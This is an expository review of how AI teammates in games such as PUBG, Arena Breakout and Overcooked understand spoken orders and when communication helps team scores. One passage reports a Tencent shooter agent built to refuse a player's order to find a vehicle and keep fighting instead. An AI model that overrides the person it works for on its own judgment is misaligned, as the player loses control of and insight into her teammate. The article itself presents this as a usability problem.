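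DPT-Agent (2025) has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part is made of code and a finite-state machine, a set of modes with rules for switching between them. While it carries out the game's cooking tasks, the slow part infers the partner's intentions and reviews recent play. The developers wanted the agent to make decisions without explicit instructions, so it is mainly an attempt to interpret a partner's actions faster, not to speed up conversation.

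### One spoken order, step by step

F.A.C.U.L. is Tencent's talking teammate for *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, and PUBG Ally is one that the South Korean company Krafton built for *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. If a player in either shooter said, "Cover me, then loot that house," the two systems would handle the order in broadly similar ways, and either could lose part of the player's meaning at any step.

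Speech recognition turns a player's speech into text. The text leaves out her tone, so a panicked shout and an idle suggestion can look the same. It also leaves out where she was looking when she said "that". A small error can change the meaning. If she said "then I'll loot that house" and the program missed "I'll", the agent would take it as an order and loot the house itself. Players also use slang, abbreviations and nicknames for places. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which supplies much of PUBG Ally's software, published an interview in which Krafton's developers said they had studied how English-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking players talk.

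The language model also needs information about the match, which it usually gets as text. *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (2024), an earlier project in PUBG, gave the model an enemy's position as "West". If that is one of eight directions, it covers 45 degrees, which at 100 metres is an arc about 79 metres long, with room for several houses. PUBG Ally gets more exact descriptions, such as 24 of 30 bullets left and 78% health. It retrieves them when needed, through separate queries for its own condition, its teammate, nearby items and the fighting. This keeps the text short, but the model can miss something it didn't query. Krafton trained it to check again instead of relying on earlier results.

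The next step is to find the intent. F.A.C.U.L.'s smaller model would split the order into "cover me" and "loot that house", then look for an action and a target in each. It also labels who should act. In the developers' example, a player tells the agent to hold position at a red door and adds that she will grab the loot herself. Only the first half is an order, and an agent that treated her plan as another order would abandon the door.

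To find the object a player means, F.A.C.U.L. compares her words with the labels of objects in the game and, if this produces too few candidates, with pictures of them. It ranks the candidates partly by where she is and which way she is facing. For longer descriptions, it searches in stages, finding the first floor of a motel, then a red sofa on that floor, then a cardboard box near the sofa. The phrase "that house" contains almost no description, so the program has to rely mostly on her position and direction. If she has already turned to face an enemy, it may choose the wrong house.

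The word "then" in the player's order doesn't specify when the agent should stop covering her. It could stop when she reaches shelter, when no enemy has appeared for ten seconds, or when she gives another order. F.A.C.U.L.'s larger model writes its plans as short Python programs that call ready-made actions such as moving, attacking and opening a door. Python can express any of these stopping conditions, but the model still has to choose one that the player never mentioned.

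A behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions that the game checks repeatedly, carries out the plan. For example, the tree might have the teammate shoot if an enemy is close and otherwise continue with the order. Developers build the tree in advance, so it runs fast but can only do what they included. If a player says "Cover me", the teammate might stay nearby and shoot at visible enemies, even if she wanted it to watch the window behind her.

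Finally, the agent answers aloud. A reply such as "Covering you" is evidence that it has understood the order, which Clark and Brennan's account of grounding requires. But the language model produces the words and the behaviour tree controls the body, so the agent can promise cover while running the other way. According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, Krafton's chief AI officer, Lee Kang-wook, said it was hard to control speech and action at the same time without them conflicting.

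F.A.C.U.L. takes 613 milliseconds on average to work out the player's intent and find the target. The player probably waits longer, because the tests seem to exclude recognizing speech and producing the spoken reply. Its developers consider delays of 100 to 800 milliseconds acceptable in a cooperative shooter, which would leave 187 milliseconds for those two steps.

Krafton's developers gave NVIDIA no such figures, but they explained how they shortened the delay. They had tried language models on remote servers, but the replies often came too late for conversation in a squad. PUBG Ally's model therefore runs on the player's computer. The developers also keep most of its instructions the same from one turn to the next, so it can reuse earlier calculations and process only what has changed.

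### Passing doubtful orders to a larger model

F.A.C.U.L.'s smaller model has 104 million parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training), and its larger one has 1.5 billion. The smaller model handles an order if its confidence in the meaning is high enough. Otherwise, the order goes to the larger model.

This works only if the smaller model is unsure when it ought to be. The developers therefore included orders in its training that it couldn't handle, such as ones that depend on context or require some reasoning. For these orders, they trained it to produce answers with high entropy:

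H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible meaning. With four possible meanings, H is 1.39 if the model gives each 25%, and 0.17 if it gives one 97% and the others 1% each.

The developers tested the system on 2,550 orders from 100 sessions of play. Players had marked each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who regularly play shooters supplied the right answers for the failed responses.

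| Version | Orders interpreted correctly | Orders the larger model decided | Orders per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 74.9% | none | 1,672 | 412 ms |
| Larger model only | 90.8% | all | 245 | 392 ms |
| Both | 88.6% | 402 | 813 | 470 ms |

The larger model by itself was the most accurate, and it answered slightly faster than the two models combined. But combining them lets the same hardware handle more than three times as many orders per second, which matters to a company with a very large number of players.

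When the developers replaced the specially trained small model with an ordinary one, the larger model handled only 229 orders, and accuracy fell to 83.1%. The ordinary model evidently kept many orders that it should have passed on.

The complete system, which also has to find the target, was right 87.2% of the time. At about 25 orders per session, roughly three would go wrong. All errors count equally in this figure, although opening the wrong door may do more harm than taking cover behind the wrong tree.

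The developers also asked 24 regular players to compare the system with random human teammates, a command wheel (a menu of fixed orders) and playing alone. The players favoured F.A.C.U.L. for interacting with a teammate, having orders carried out accurately and working together efficiently. They rated F.A.C.U.L. and random human teammates the most enjoyable and the most helpful for winning. The command wheel came last on most questions.

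All 24 players already had experience with the system, so the study probably missed people who had tried it and given up. Their answers about winning were opinions rather than match results. The wheel offered only simple orders without specific targets, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of speaking from the benefit of having more orders to choose from. A fairer comparison would use a menu that let players select "loot" and then click on a house.

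### Refused orders and talking squads

Another Tencent team has built a shooter agent that can refuse a player's order. Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders* describes an August 2026 presentation by the team's head, Jing-Wen Yang. The agent has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part is a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. It reads maps and written situation reports, then issues a short sequence of skills, such as walking to a vehicle and driving to a destination. The fast part carries out the sequence. If an enemy appears on the way, the agent cancels the remaining skills and plans again. Because the slow model doesn't need to make a decision every moment, its delay does less harm.

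The fast part consists of neural networks that learned separate skills by trial and error. The combat network trained in fights between two agents. It received 1 point for eliminating its opponent and lost 0.01 points per time step, so a win after 40 steps scored 0.6. This reward taught it to win duels quickly, but not to stay close to a human partner who needs protection. Protecting the partner would have to come from how the slow part chooses and combines skills.

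The agent first classifies each of the player's remarks as casual chat, which doesn't affect its plans, or a tactical request, which it weighs against the situation. If the player calls for a retreat when the agent's health is low, it stops fighting, finds cover and heals. If she tells it to find a vehicle while it is fighting an enemy at close range, it refuses and keeps fighting.

That refusal may keep the agent alive, but it can also make the agent harder for the player to understand. Unless the agent says it is refusing, she can't tell whether it heard her. Yang named keeping an agent's words, intentions and actions consistent as a remaining challenge, because players need that consistency to understand what the agent is doing.

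With several artificial teammates, the slow part also has to decide who does what. Qualcomm's MindSand does this in *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. A language model turns the player's spoken order into a coordinated plan for the squad, including both dialogue and actions, while the game's existing systems still handle movement, according to *Brains on the Battlefield* (2026), the AI and Games Conference's announcement of a talk by Qualcomm's Murali Mantravadi. If the player says, "Cover me, then loot that house," one soldier could cover her while another loots the house, so the squad wouldn't have to decide when the first job ends. But this plan would ignore the word "then", and she may have had a reason for wanting the jobs done in that order.

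Ubisoft's Teammates, a prototype revealed in November 2025 and included in the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, also has a talking squad. The player gives spoken orders to two artificial squadmates and can consult a separate voice assistant. The player starts without a weapon and has to rely on the squadmates to deal with enemies. This makes talking necessary, much as the Forced Coordination kitchen makes handing over ingredients necessary. Even if players talk a lot in the prototype, they might not find talking useful in a game where they could shoot for themselves.

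### How Krafton trained PUBG Ally

PUBG is a battle royale game in which players search a map for weapons and fight until one player or team is left. Krafton calls PUBG Ally a "co-playable character", one that plays alongside the user instead of filling a scripted role. Its language model has 2 billion parameters and shares the graphics card with the game. Krafton compressed the model so that the whole system could run on NVIDIA RTX cards with 8 gigabytes of memory.

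A model this small can't learn everything about the game, so Krafton limited what it had to learn. The public version played on one map, Sanhok, in one mode and with a fixed list of items. A much larger "teacher" model received a full description of the map, the weapons and Ally's abilities, and produced sample responses. The developers then trained the small model to respond in the same way. The samples also taught it when to look something up and what it couldn't do.

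Krafton also needed records of people playing with the agent. Inven Global reports that the company rented entire internet cafés, where more than 1,000 players completed about 40,000 matches with successive versions of Ally. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* puts the training data at nearly 39,000 recorded sessions. Because the two numbers are so close, these are probably largely the same matches. If so, most of the sessions came from recruited testers before the public release.

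Krafton first ranked the versions with its own formula, a weighted sum of measures of dialogue and action. The testers' rankings were very different, so the company kept adjusting the weights to match what the testers valued. Changing the weights can change which version ranks first. In a made-up example, one version scores 8 for dialogue and 5 for action, and another scores 5 and 7. The first version wins by 7.1 to 5.6 if dialogue counts for 70% of the total, but the second wins by 6.4 to 5.9 if dialogue counts for 30%.

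Adjusting the weights was sensible for a commercial product, since a formula that doesn't match players' opinions predicts poorly what they will enjoy. It also means Krafton selected Ally partly for being liked. A favourable survey afterwards is evidence that this selection worked, but much weaker evidence that Ally coordinates well, because players may like a teammate for its voice, jokes or good memory.

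Between matches, Ally keeps a record of earlier games and a profile of each player, with details such as their name, preferred weapons and favourite places to land. After one tester asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, it searched for one in later matches without being asked again. Friends who play together build up common ground in a similar way. Ally's memory saves the player from repeating an order, though she may have to correct Ally when her preferences change.

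### The public beta

Krafton ran a public test of Ally from 17 June to 1 July 2026. Each player formed a two-person team with a character called Ella and could speak to her in English, Korean or Chinese.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that, in Krafton's player survey, recommendations were 25.1 points net positive among players whose participation was confirmed by the game's records. This figure is the share of favourable answers minus the share of unfavourable ones, so it could reflect quite different receptions, such as 55.1% in favour and 30% against, or 35.1% in favour and 10% against.

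Checking the records removes people who gave an opinion without having played, but it doesn't make the remaining respondents representative. They had chosen to try an artificial teammate, owned a suitable graphics card and were willing to answer questions about the teammate. Each of these is probably more common among people who like the technology.

Reviews were mixed. A reviewer at All Things How found that Ella could mark an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees and then insist there were none when some were plainly visible. She reported that a care package (a crate of supplies) was gone while it was still there. Once, she didn't fire while an enemy shot from point-blank range. The reviewer also disliked her refusal to talk about anything outside the match, which made her feel flat compared with a real squad. TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* was also unfavourable.

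These are early impressions from journalists, so they don't show how common the problems were. Ally's queries to the game should prevent the mistakes about enemies and supplies, but the model may have answered without making a query or used an outdated result. The game may also define "in sight" differently from the player. The failure to fire needs a different explanation, because in Krafton's design the behaviour tree should handle immediate combat without waiting for the language model.

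On 29 July, Krafton's chief executive, Kim Chang-han, told investors that players had responded well to Ally's quality and to how fun it was (문, 2026, *크래프톤 "펍지 엘라이, 긍정적 반응 얻어…업그레이드 버전 개발 중"*). The company was working on an improved version and considering whether it could make money from it.

Krafton wants the improved version to do more than win more fights. Two weeks earlier, Seong Jun-sik, who heads its research on AI for games, had said that players dislike bots that play too well. 곽 (2026), in *크래프톤 "AI 봇 너무 잘하면 이용자가 싫어해…사람 같은 캐릭터 목표"*, quotes him as saying that Ally's skill could range from merely filling an empty place to playing as well as a person. He said the goal was a humanlike character that people would want as a partner.

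Seong's remark seems to conflict with the results from *Honor of Kings*, where players gave their highest ratings to the agents that won most often. But those agents had also learned to give and follow sensible commands, so players may have liked them for more than their skill. A teammate that kills every enemy before the player can aim may win the match but leave her with nothing to do. The remark could also apply to bots as opponents, since people have an obvious reason to dislike an enemy they can't beat. Seong offered it as a developer's observation and gave no figures.

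Ally's popularity doesn't show whether talking improved coordination. To find out, Krafton would have to give some players the same Ella without a voice, or with a command wheel instead of a microphone, and compare how the teams played. Its developers told NVIDIA about comparisons between candidate models. Those comparisons can identify which version players prefer, but they can't isolate the effect of talking if every version talks.

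Win rates from the beta wouldn't settle the question either. Players competed against other pairs of one person and one artificial teammate, and only one pair could win each match, so improving Ella for everyone would not change the average win rate. Match records could be more useful if they showed how quickly Ella revived the player after a request, or how often the two attacked the same enemy. Even then, Krafton would need the same figures from pairs that couldn't talk for comparison.

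## Whether talking improves the team's score

The most direct way to find out whether talking helps is to compare teams that can talk with teams that can't, using the same game and agent. Zhang and colleagues did this in the burger kitchen and found that teams in which both players could send messages scored lower than teams that couldn't send any.

### The burger-kitchen experiment

Zhang and colleagues' agent uses GPT-4o mini to produce a new plan every 25 time steps. The model can send the player a message at the same time, for instance to announce that the agent will make the next beef burger. A separate belief module updates a description of the player's habits every 75 steps. A 500-step game therefore allows about 20 plans and six updates to the description.

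If, according to the description, the player usually takes the most urgent order, the agent can start on the next one. But if she changes her habits just after an update, the agent makes two more plans from the old description before the module replaces it.

Sixty-eight people took part, in four groups. In the first group, both the player and the agent could send messages; in the second, only the player could; in the third, only the agent could; and in the fourth, neither could. Each person played with two versions of the agent, one with the belief module and one without, and the researchers compared the best scores.

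The best scores averaged about 164 to 165 when both sides could send messages and 177 to 181 when neither could. The 12-to-17-point gap is roughly the value of one lettuce burger, or 7% to 9% of the score.

The belief module made no significant difference to the score, but players felt that the agent with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.336).

Players made little use of their own messages. Most sent fewer than one per game, and most thought that communicating added to their burden.

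### Why the teams that could talk scored less

Players had to take a hand off the movement keys to click a message, and their cooks stood still while they did. This pause probably explains why people sent so few messages, but it can't explain the gap of 12 to 17 points in scores. A team that scores 180 points in 500 steps earns 0.36 points per step, or 0.18 per cook if both contribute equally. At that rate, one cook would have to stand idle for 67 to 94 steps to lose that many points, which is much longer than one click takes.

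Reading the agent's messages is a more plausible explanation. If the agent sent all 20 messages it was allowed, each would need to distract the player for only three to five steps to account for the whole gap. But then performance should have dropped about as much in the group where only the agent could send messages, and Zhang and colleagues conclude only that two-way communication lowers performance. Perhaps the agent planned worse when it also had to handle the player's messages, though it received very few of them.

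There is therefore a serious possibility that the result is due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 17 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation, but only about a 30% chance of detecting half that. Significant differences found in small groups also tend to be larger than the true difference.

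Using each player's best score adds another uncertainty, because a best score depends on how much the scores vary as well as on their average. Suppose that everyone plays three games and both groups average 150, with a standard deviation of 35 without messages and 17 with them. The expected best scores would be about 180 and 164. Messages would have made the teams' scores steadier without lowering the average, yet the best scores would differ by about as much as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study. Comparing the groups' average scores would show whether messages made the teams worse.

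The paper's discussion of failures such as pan fires also goes further than its reported results. It can't be used to explain the gap.

Even if the loss is real, the experiment tested communication in a game where players had little to tell each other. Both players could see the whole kitchen, so a message could reveal only a plan, which the next few moves would often reveal anyway. Speaking would also have left the player's hands free, and the human pairs in *Portal 2* reached their first milestones faster with voice than without it.

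GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and a better one might have sent fewer or more useful messages. Newer experiments with people don't necessarily test whether it would. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), which introduced DPT-Agent, had 68 valid participants, but they coordinated with the agents by playing on the keyboard. A better score in such a study could come from better cooking or better inference, without any conversation.

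### Talking while the game is paused

A smaller experiment in Overcooked came out differently. For *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, 16 people each played twelve 60-second rounds, with four agents in each of three kitchens. The agents used GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, and differed in how much they said:

- The **inactive** agent neither sent nor answered messages.
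- The **passive** agent answered requests and otherwise kept quiet.
- The **active** agent also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds.
- The **superactive** agent gave the player an instruction for every job.

In the easiest kitchen, teams with the passive agent scored 83.6 points on average, significantly more than teams with any other agent. The average over all four agents was 53.6, so the other three must have averaged about 44. Teams with the inactive agent scored lowest. Being able to ask for something therefore seems to have helped, even in a simple kitchen that both players could see.

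Unlike in the burger kitchen, the game stopped whenever the player and the agent discussed strategy, and resumed only when the player ended the conversation. The player therefore lost no cooking time by asking the agent to put onions on the counter. In the burger kitchen, orders kept expiring while the player looked for the right button.

Even though the game paused for messages, the active and superactive agents did worse than the passive one in the easy kitchen. The researchers suspect that constant messages distracted people. A player who already knows to fetch an onion still has to read the instruction to fetch one, even though it doesn't help her.

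The agents that spoke up unprompted became more useful in the harder kitchens, which had more dead ends. The hardest kitchen also had orders that mixed onions and tomatoes. The superactive agent overtook the passive one in the medium kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, the active and superactive agents both beat the other two, and the active agent did best. Some players complained that they understood the hard kitchen better than the agent did, so they had to spend effort judging its suggestions.

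The scores could easily have been different, because a correct soup was worth 53 points and the result of a one-minute round could depend on whether the team delivered one more before time ran out. The paper also gives two scores for the passive agent in the easy kitchen, 83.6 in one passage and close to 40 in another. The lower figure may belong to the inactive agent. The general pattern, in which advice helps more as the kitchen gets harder, is plausible, but a study of 16 people is too small to establish how hard the kitchen must be before advice helps more than it hinders.

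### A treasure that only one player can see

Talking should help more when each player can see something the other can't. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) tests this with a computer version of the board game *Gnomes at Night*. Two players take turns moving a single piece through a 9 × 9 maze. Each sees a different set of walls, which block only her own moves. Only one of them can see where the treasure is.

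A silent partner's moves reveal some of this information, but slowly. If the piece moves right, the other player learns that there is no wall on that side of the square. If it moves left, she can't tell whether a wall blocked the way right or her partner preferred left, but her partner could tell her in one sentence.

The agent uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to translate each message into one of nine labels, called flags. Five stand for moves (right, up, left, down and staying put), and the other four stand for acceptance, rejection, a question and no response. A search program then simulates possible continuations of the game and chooses a move. If several moves look equally good, it takes the one the player asked for.

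The agent also asks the player for a particular next move. If she replies that a wall is in the way, the agent records that she can't make that move from that square and leaves it out of later simulations. Over a round, the agent builds a rough map of walls that it can't see. The map includes some walls that don't exist, because people make mistakes and the language model sometimes misreads their replies. On a set of recorded human conversations, the model picked the right flag 74% of the time. When the researchers asked it to predict the next move directly, it was right 53% of the time.

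Chen and colleagues recruited 150 people to play five rounds each, either with another person, with this agent or with a mute agent that used the same search program. Because the two agents shared a search program, comparing them isolates the effect of communication fairly well. People needed fewer turns with the talking agent than with the mute one in four of the five rounds, and the difference across all rounds was significant. Pairs of people did better than people playing with either agent.

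The statistics probably overstate how certain this result is, because they treat the data as 630 independent observations even though each team contributed five rounds. A team that communicates badly in round 1 will tend to do so in round 2, so five rounds from one team provide less evidence than five rounds from different teams.

Round 5 was the exception. A long wall blocked every direct route to the treasure, so the players had to agree on a detour. The talking agent did no better than the mute one in this round, and pairs of people did far better than both. The flags helped little because they could signal only one move at a time, such as "go left", and not a whole plan, such as "go left until you pass the wall, then come back along the top".

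| Team | Average messages per round | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 7.35 and 7.34 | 14.89 and 11.88 |
| Person with talking agent | 9.24 from the person | 11.81 |
| | 17.57 from the agent | 25.41 |

The agent sent about twice as many messages as its human partner, and its messages were about twice as long. Pairs of people needed fewer messages and turns. The researchers suggest that the agent got its information by asking a lot of questions, whereas people shared the conversation more equally.

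Rounds with the talking agent took less time than rounds with the mute agent, or about the same time, in four of the five mazes. Talking apparently saved enough turns to make up for the time spent reading and typing. Messages used up no moves, and the maze didn't change while someone typed. In a real-time game, this much text might have hurt the team more than it helped.

Players therefore had more to tell each other in the *Gnomes at Night* maze than in the burger kitchen, and talking interfered less with play. An experiment would have to vary these two factors separately to show which mattered more, for example by hiding the orders from one cook in the burger kitchen and changing nothing else.

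People don't necessarily adjust how much they say to how much their partner can see. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compared pairs that shared a view of the task with pairs that didn't. The researchers expected a shared view to change how much the pairs communicated, but found no significant effect.

### How much human teams talk

Research on human teams offers more data, though most of it doesn't come from experiments that switch a communication channel on and off. The broadest source is *Does Team Communication Represent A One-Size-Fits-All Approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies. It found that the quality of a team's communication had a significantly stronger relationship with its performance than the frequency did, and concluded that researchers need to distinguish between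 types of communication.

This fits the results from games. In Honor of Kings, for instance, agents that chose their commands carefully won more often than silent ones, and agents that chose at random won less often. But part of the advantage of quality may come from how researchers measure it. According to *Are two naïve and distributed heads better than one?*, a study of teams in a demanding real-time task, researchers typically ask team members to rate the quality of their communication after the task. People who have just done well may remember their conversations as clearer than they were. Frequency is easy to count, but according to the same study, it may partly reflect how hard the team had to think.

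*Desert Herding*, a research game from a group at Macquarie University, illustrates this second problem. Three ground players try to drive robots into a circle in the middle of a desert. The robots run away from anyone who comes within 10 metres. A fourth player, the drone operator, can't touch the robots but has a map that shows where everyone is. For *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry*, Simpson, Nalepka and colleagues (2022) recorded ten teams of four and analysed the last of their four sessions, when the players were well practised.

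In half of the trials, fog reduced the ground players' view from more than 150 metres to about 10. The operator's map still worked, so the operator knew much more than they did. In trials without late surprises, operators talked for 63% to 64% of the time in fog, compared with 47% to 51% in clear weather. The teams still took longer to round up the robots in fog than in clear weather, and the ground players' searches overlapped more.

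The paper is inconsistent about how much the ground players spoke in fog. Its text reports that they spoke more, but its table shows each of them speaking slightly less, about 19% to 20% of the time in fog compared with 21% to 24% without it. The table fits better with another analysis in the paper, which found less conversation among the ground players in fog.

After allowing for fog and the number of robots, Simpson and colleagues found that teams did worse when the ground players talked more. Trials took about 15 seconds longer when these players spent 10 percentage points more of their time talking (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 28 seconds). They found no such relationship for the operator.

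When a robot escapes, people shout about it and the trial takes longer. The escape could cause both, so the link between them doesn't show that ground players should keep quiet. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports a result that seems to favor more talk. As the control task got harder, human teams talked slightly more, while teams with an AI agent talked less, and the paper suggests that the reduced talk may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. Neither result shows what would happen if a team said more or less in the same situation.

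A follow-up to *Desert Herding* is more informative because it changed how the players got their information. It gave the ground players the map on their own screens, and fog no longer affected the teams' performance. Evidently, teams had done worse in fog because the ground players lacked information that the operator's speech only partly replaced.

Simpson and colleagues describe the operator as a bottleneck, because one person has to decide whom to address next. If each report took three seconds, each of three ground players would get a new one every nine seconds. A robot can run at up to 10 metres per second, so a nine-second-old report could be wrong by as much as 90 metres, and the player can see only 10 metres. A map, by contrast, stays up to date, and all three players can look at it at the same time.

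### When a message is worth sending

A message pays if the points it is expected to gain exceed the points that both players lose by sending and receiving it. The gain can be worked out in two steps. Let G be the number of points at stake if the teammate makes the right choice instead of the wrong one, and p the chance of the right choice without a message. Without a message, the expected gain is

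p × G

A message can help only in the remaining cases, which have a probability of 1 − p. If q is the chance that the teammate understands the message and acts on it in time, the expected gain with a message is

p × G + (1 − p) × q × G

The difference between the two is what the message adds. It has to be larger than the cost:

q × (1 − p) × G > tₛvₛ + tᵣvᵣ

Here tₛ and tᵣ are the time steps that the sender and the receiver lose, and vₛ and vᵣ are the points that each would otherwise have earned per step. The formula assumes that a message never turns a right choice into a wrong one. If it sometimes does, the expected loss must be added to the right-hand side.

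Suppose a player in the burger kitchen has fetched beef and then lettuce. In the earlier example, the agent gives a probability of 0.79 to the beef and lettuce burger. If it guesses wrong, it makes a second copy of her burger and the team misses out on 20 points from another order. If she told the agent what she was making, it would understand in time with a probability of 0.9, so the message would add 0.9 × 0.21 × 20, or about 3.8 points on average.

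If she needs 10 steps to find and click the message, and a cook earns 0.18 points per step, she gives up 1.8 points to send it. The message is worth sending because it adds more than that. If the agent were already 95% sure, the message would add only 0.9 points, and she would do better to keep cooking.

The loss of 0.18 points per step is an average, and the actual loss depends a lot on when she looks away. Suppose there is beef in the pan, and looking away for 10 steps brings a 10% chance that it burns and the order expires. She would then lose 10 points for the missed order and the 20 she would have earned. This risk adds 3 points to the expected loss, raising it from 1.8 to 4.8, so the same message is no longer worth sending. A good teammate would wait until the beef was out of the pan, unless the message would be too late by then.

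An artificial teammate can write a sentence while its cook keeps working, so writing may take almost no time away from its play. The person has to take time to read it, so a program that accounts only for its own lost time will send too many messages.

Researchers can directly measure part of the time that talking takes. *When robots reshape teams*, a study of search-and-rescue teams, measured how long people stopped moving to discuss what to do next. The average was 1.02 seconds without a robot in the team and 6.16 seconds with one. This measure includes only complete stops, but a player who keeps walking while listening may also miss something.

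Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested an assistant that weighs the drawbacks of speaking. In the experiment, 114 people watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and clicked on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. Beforehand, they were briefed on either 75% or 30% of the problems to come.

Half of the participants, roughly, had a voice assistant that described every problem in full, in the order in which the problems arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The others had one that planned its alerts around what the listener already knew. It scored a possible message u about a problem x as

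log L(x | u) − C(u)

L(x | u) is the probability that the listener identifies the right problem after hearing the message, and C(u) is the penalty for saying it. A full alert such as "drone 3, battery low" took 2.8 seconds on average, and a short one such as "battery low" took 1.7. If the penalty is 0.1 per second of speech and the full alert is always understood, the short one scores higher whenever the listener has at least a 90% chance of understanding it. The short alert is the better choice for someone who has been told to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, but otherwise the assistant should name the drone.

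| Problems covered by the briefing | Detected with full alerts | Detected with planned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 86.0% |

The planned alerts helped significantly only when people knew little in advance. People found the right problem after 95.3% of the short alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. After a short alert ended, they needed about 0.6 seconds longer to work it out, but they still clicked about half a second earlier because the alert ended sooner.

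The assistant used the time it saved to announce problems that people didn't expect. It announced 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefings, while the assistant that described everything in full announced 38.3%. Late in each scene, the full-description assistant had used up its speaking time and announced none of the new problems. People working with it detected 47.3% of those problems by themselves, while people working with the first assistant detected 89.5%.

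Das and colleagues can't attribute the improvement to short messages alone, because the planning assistant also differed from the other assistant in what it announced and when. Both assistants talked, so the experiment doesn't show whether talking is better than silence. The researchers also controlled what people knew by briefing them, whereas an artificial teammate in a cooking game would have to estimate whether the player had noticed a new order. If it guessed wrong, it might leave out information the player needed.

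## How communication fails and what it costs

Suppose that two orders are open in the burger kitchen, a beef burger worth 20 points and a lettuce burger worth 15, and each cook has time to make one. In this constructed example, the agent sends the message "I'll make the beef burger". If the person then makes the lettuce burger, the team gains 35 points. If the message fails, she may make a beef burger too. One of the two burgers earns 20 points, but the team loses 10 for serving the other as a wrong dish and another 10 when the lettuce order expires:

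20 − 10 − 10 = 0

The duplicate leaves the team 35 points worse off, about a fifth of a typical best score in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A failed message won't always lead to a duplicate, because the person might choose the lettuce burger anyway. If she is equally likely to choose either burger, a message that works adds 17.5 points on average, because she would have avoided the duplicate half the time without it.

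The loss also depends on how soon the cooks notice that they are making the same thing.

| When they notice | Points | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person starts on the beef | 20 + 15 = 35 | 0 |
| With both burgers made, but too late to make the lettuce burger | 20 − 10 = 10 | 25 |
| After serving both burgers | 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 | 35 |

In the middle case, the cooks could keep the spare burger for the next beef order and recover some of the loss.

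### Seven steps at which a message can fail

The agent's message can fail at any of seven steps, and each failure can leave the team with two identical burgers.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding to send | The agent chooses the beef burger but doesn't tell the person. |
| Wording | It writes "I'll do that one", which could mean either order. |
| Being noticed | The person is watching the pan and misses the message. |
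| Being understood | She thinks the agent means the next beef order, not this one. |
| Being accepted | She understands, but wants to make the beef burger herself. |
| Being acted on in time | She agrees, but only after cooking her own beef. |
| Being confirmed | She switches to lettuce without replying. The agent assumes she missed the message and switches to lettuce too. |

Clark and Brennan's four states, from not noticing a message to understanding it, cover only the middle of this sequence.

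The best-known evidence on what happens when an artificial teammate fails to share information comes from a flight simulation, not a game. Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke studied three-member crews that flew a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator and photographer were people, and in some crews a computer program acted as the pilot. The program answered requests but seldom volunteered information. Crews with the program as pilot exchanged less information than all-human crews. They also handled targets less efficiently than crews with an inexperienced human pilot, although their overall mission scores were about as high.

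A teammate who has to ask for information loses time asking and waiting, and she can't ask about a change she doesn't know about. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) cites Demir's work as evidence that poor interaction with an artificial teammate disrupts coordination as well as the exchange of information. The problem is probably smaller in the burger kitchen, where both cooks see everything.

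Wording caused trouble when a person directed two repair robots by voice in a simulated spacecraft. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, counted only half of people's instructions as correctly formed. The software couldn't interpret some of the rest. The robots understood but couldn't carry out others, such as an order to repair a fuel tube that the person hadn't switched off.

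Players may also miss or ignore a message, as they can in the burger kitchen while busy cooking. In the third study of DARPA's Minecraft programme, artificial advisers sent text messages to teams of three people, who talked to each other by voice. *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) examines how 13 teams responded to one of these advisers. One team acknowledged aloud five of the eight messages it received, two teams acknowledged none, and the rest acknowledged one or two each. Players acknowledged 14 of 38 reminders about the stage of the mission and 8 of 38 messages about requests or inactivity, but none of the congratulations. They may have read more messages than they acknowledged, since a congratulation doesn't need an answer.

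The adviser also misunderstood the players. Players could place markers to show where victims or blocked rooms were, and the adviser treated these as requests for help. But players sometimes meant a marker only as information, or as a reminder to themselves. In one mission, the adviser suggested that someone help the player in red with several requests. When a teammate asked what the requests were, the player in red didn't know of any.

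Players can understand advice and still reject it. One team was discussing its strategy when the adviser warned that time was running out and that exploring was now less important. The player who was talking paused to consider this, but the team then continued with a plan that went against the advice. Pynadath and colleagues couldn't tell whether this left the team better or worse off. Accepting the wrong messages can do harm, as it did in Honor of Kings when agents chose at random which commands to obey.

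Even an accepted request can fail if the response comes too late, which is a particular risk with slow speech systems. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) tested teams of language models in a survival game. Some tasks required agents to act on the same target at the same moment. On the strictest of these, where acting alone earned nothing, the best team earned 18% of the available reward, and no other model's team earned more than 9%. Tasks were easier when one agent had a short time to finish what another had started.

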